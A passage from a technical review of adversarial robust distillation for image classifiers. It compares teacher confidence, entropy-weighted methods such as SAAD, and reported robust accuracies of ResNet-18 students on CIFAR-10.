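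They also propose a deeper cause, which is whether attacks on the student transfer to the teacher. An attack counts as "transferable" if the teacher's prediction on the attacked image is closer to its prediction under an attack on the teacher itself than to its prediction on the unaltered image. This held for 98% of the training images with the 46-million-parameter teacher but only 20% with the record network. Their method, SAAD, weights each image by the entropy of the teacher's prediction on the student's adversarial example. Entropy measures uncertainty, and for ten classes it runs from 0 for complete certainty to 2.3 for equal probabilities. Images on which the teacher's prediction is nearly certain therefore have little effect on the student's training.

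With the record network as teacher, SAAD raised the student's robust accuracy to 50.34%, compared with 44.42% for RSLAD averaged over three runs. This recovers most of the robustness lost by using the stronger teacher, but SAAD still did better, at 52.69%, with the weaker teacher, whose own robust accuracy was only 57.71%.

### Images that a small student can't learn

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) examines why confident labels do harm. It starts from training images that a network never learns to classify robustly. The researchers trained 60 copies of each type of network in six different ways, took each copy at its most robust, and counted the images that every copy got wrong under attack. These made up 8,979 of the 50,000 training images for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. A large teacher can therefore be right, and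 confident, about thousands of images that a small student never learns to classify robustly.

In a two-class problem, a student that can extract nothing useful from such an image gives each class a probability of 0.5. The slope of the soft-label loss with respect to the student's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the teacher's probability is also 0.5, the slope is zero and the image does not change the student. If the teacher's probability is 0.99, the slope is −0.49, and it stays large until the student's prediction moves close to the teacher's. The student can then match the teacher only by memorising accidental details of that image, and an attacker can exploit its new sensitivity to those details on other images.

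Lee and Chung prove that this happens in a two-layer network. If the teacher is uncertain about the unlearnable images, the student's robust error on new, learnable images tends to zero. If the teacher is confident about them, the error is at least about one half, as in adversarial training without a teacher. The proof establishes only that the mechanism is possible, because it assumes an extremely confident teacher and a student built to be blind to the feature it can't learn. When they replaced up to 20% of the learnable CIFAR-10 training images with unlearnable ones, the student of a confident teacher became less and less robust, while the robustness of an uncertain teacher's student hardly changed.

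They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods, with a ResNet-18 student. The confident teacher's average entropy on unlearnable images was 0.059, and the uncertain teacher's was 1.882. One of the methods, IGDM, also passes on the teacher's gradients indirectly.

| Method | Confident teacher, AutoAttack | Uncertain teacher, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% |
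| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% |

Changing the teacher changed the result by about ten points on average, while changing the method with the same teacher changed it by at most five and a half, so the choice of teacher seems to matter more than the choice of loss. Lee and Chung recommend measuring a candidate teacher's entropy on images that a single adversarially trained network gets wrong, which takes far less compute than training 60 networks. Across a wide range of public models, this entropy predicted the student's robustness well, whereas the teacher's own robust accuracy was negatively correlated with the student's robustness.

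The table shows accuracy at the end of training, so it overstates the harm for anyone who keeps the best version of the student. The confident teacher's students lost an average of 7.2 points between their peak and the end, while the uncertain teacher's lost only 0.5. If those drops were measured with the same PGD attack as the final accuracy, the peaks were about 49.7% and 55.5%, and the gap shrinks from 12.5 points to about 6. That is still larger than the gain from most changes of method.

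### How far small students have come

The best distilled ResNet-18 students in these studies have about 52.7% robust accuracy, and their teacher has 57.71%. A student can match or slightly exceed a teacher of its own size, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but students of much larger teachers are still less robust than their teachers. The gap is about five percentage points for this teacher and 23 for the record network, even with SAAD.

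The gain over training without a teacher is also uncertain. SAAD's best student is 6.2 points ahead of the TRADES baseline in its own study, but only 3.5 ahead of the TRADES ResNet-18 that Zi and colleagues trained.

Training on more data can improve a small network's robustness more than distillation does. One of the public models that Lee and Chung considered as teachers, a PreActResNet-18 with 12.6 million parameters, is nearly the same size as their student. It dates from 2021 and was adversarially trained on generated images, without distillation. Its accuracy is 87.35% on unaltered images and 58.50% under AutoAttack, almost six points above the best distilled student. A ResNet-18 can therefore be more robust than distillation from these teachers has made it. None of the distillation experiments above also trained the student on generated images, so it isn't known whether the two gains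 would add up.

These averages also don't measure how evenly the student's robustness is spread across classes. A student with 50% robust accuracy could withstand attacks on 80% of the images in five classes and only 20% in the other five. Yue and colleagues (2023) and Zhao and colleagues (2024) have studied this problem, which they call robust fairness, but the main comparisons of distillation methods still report a single figure for all classes.

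Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, train the student on the teacher's predictions for two altered versions of each image. One is an ordinary attack on the student, and the other is a nearby image on which the teacher's loss is no higher than on the original. They report consistent improvements over earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies distillation to certified robustness.
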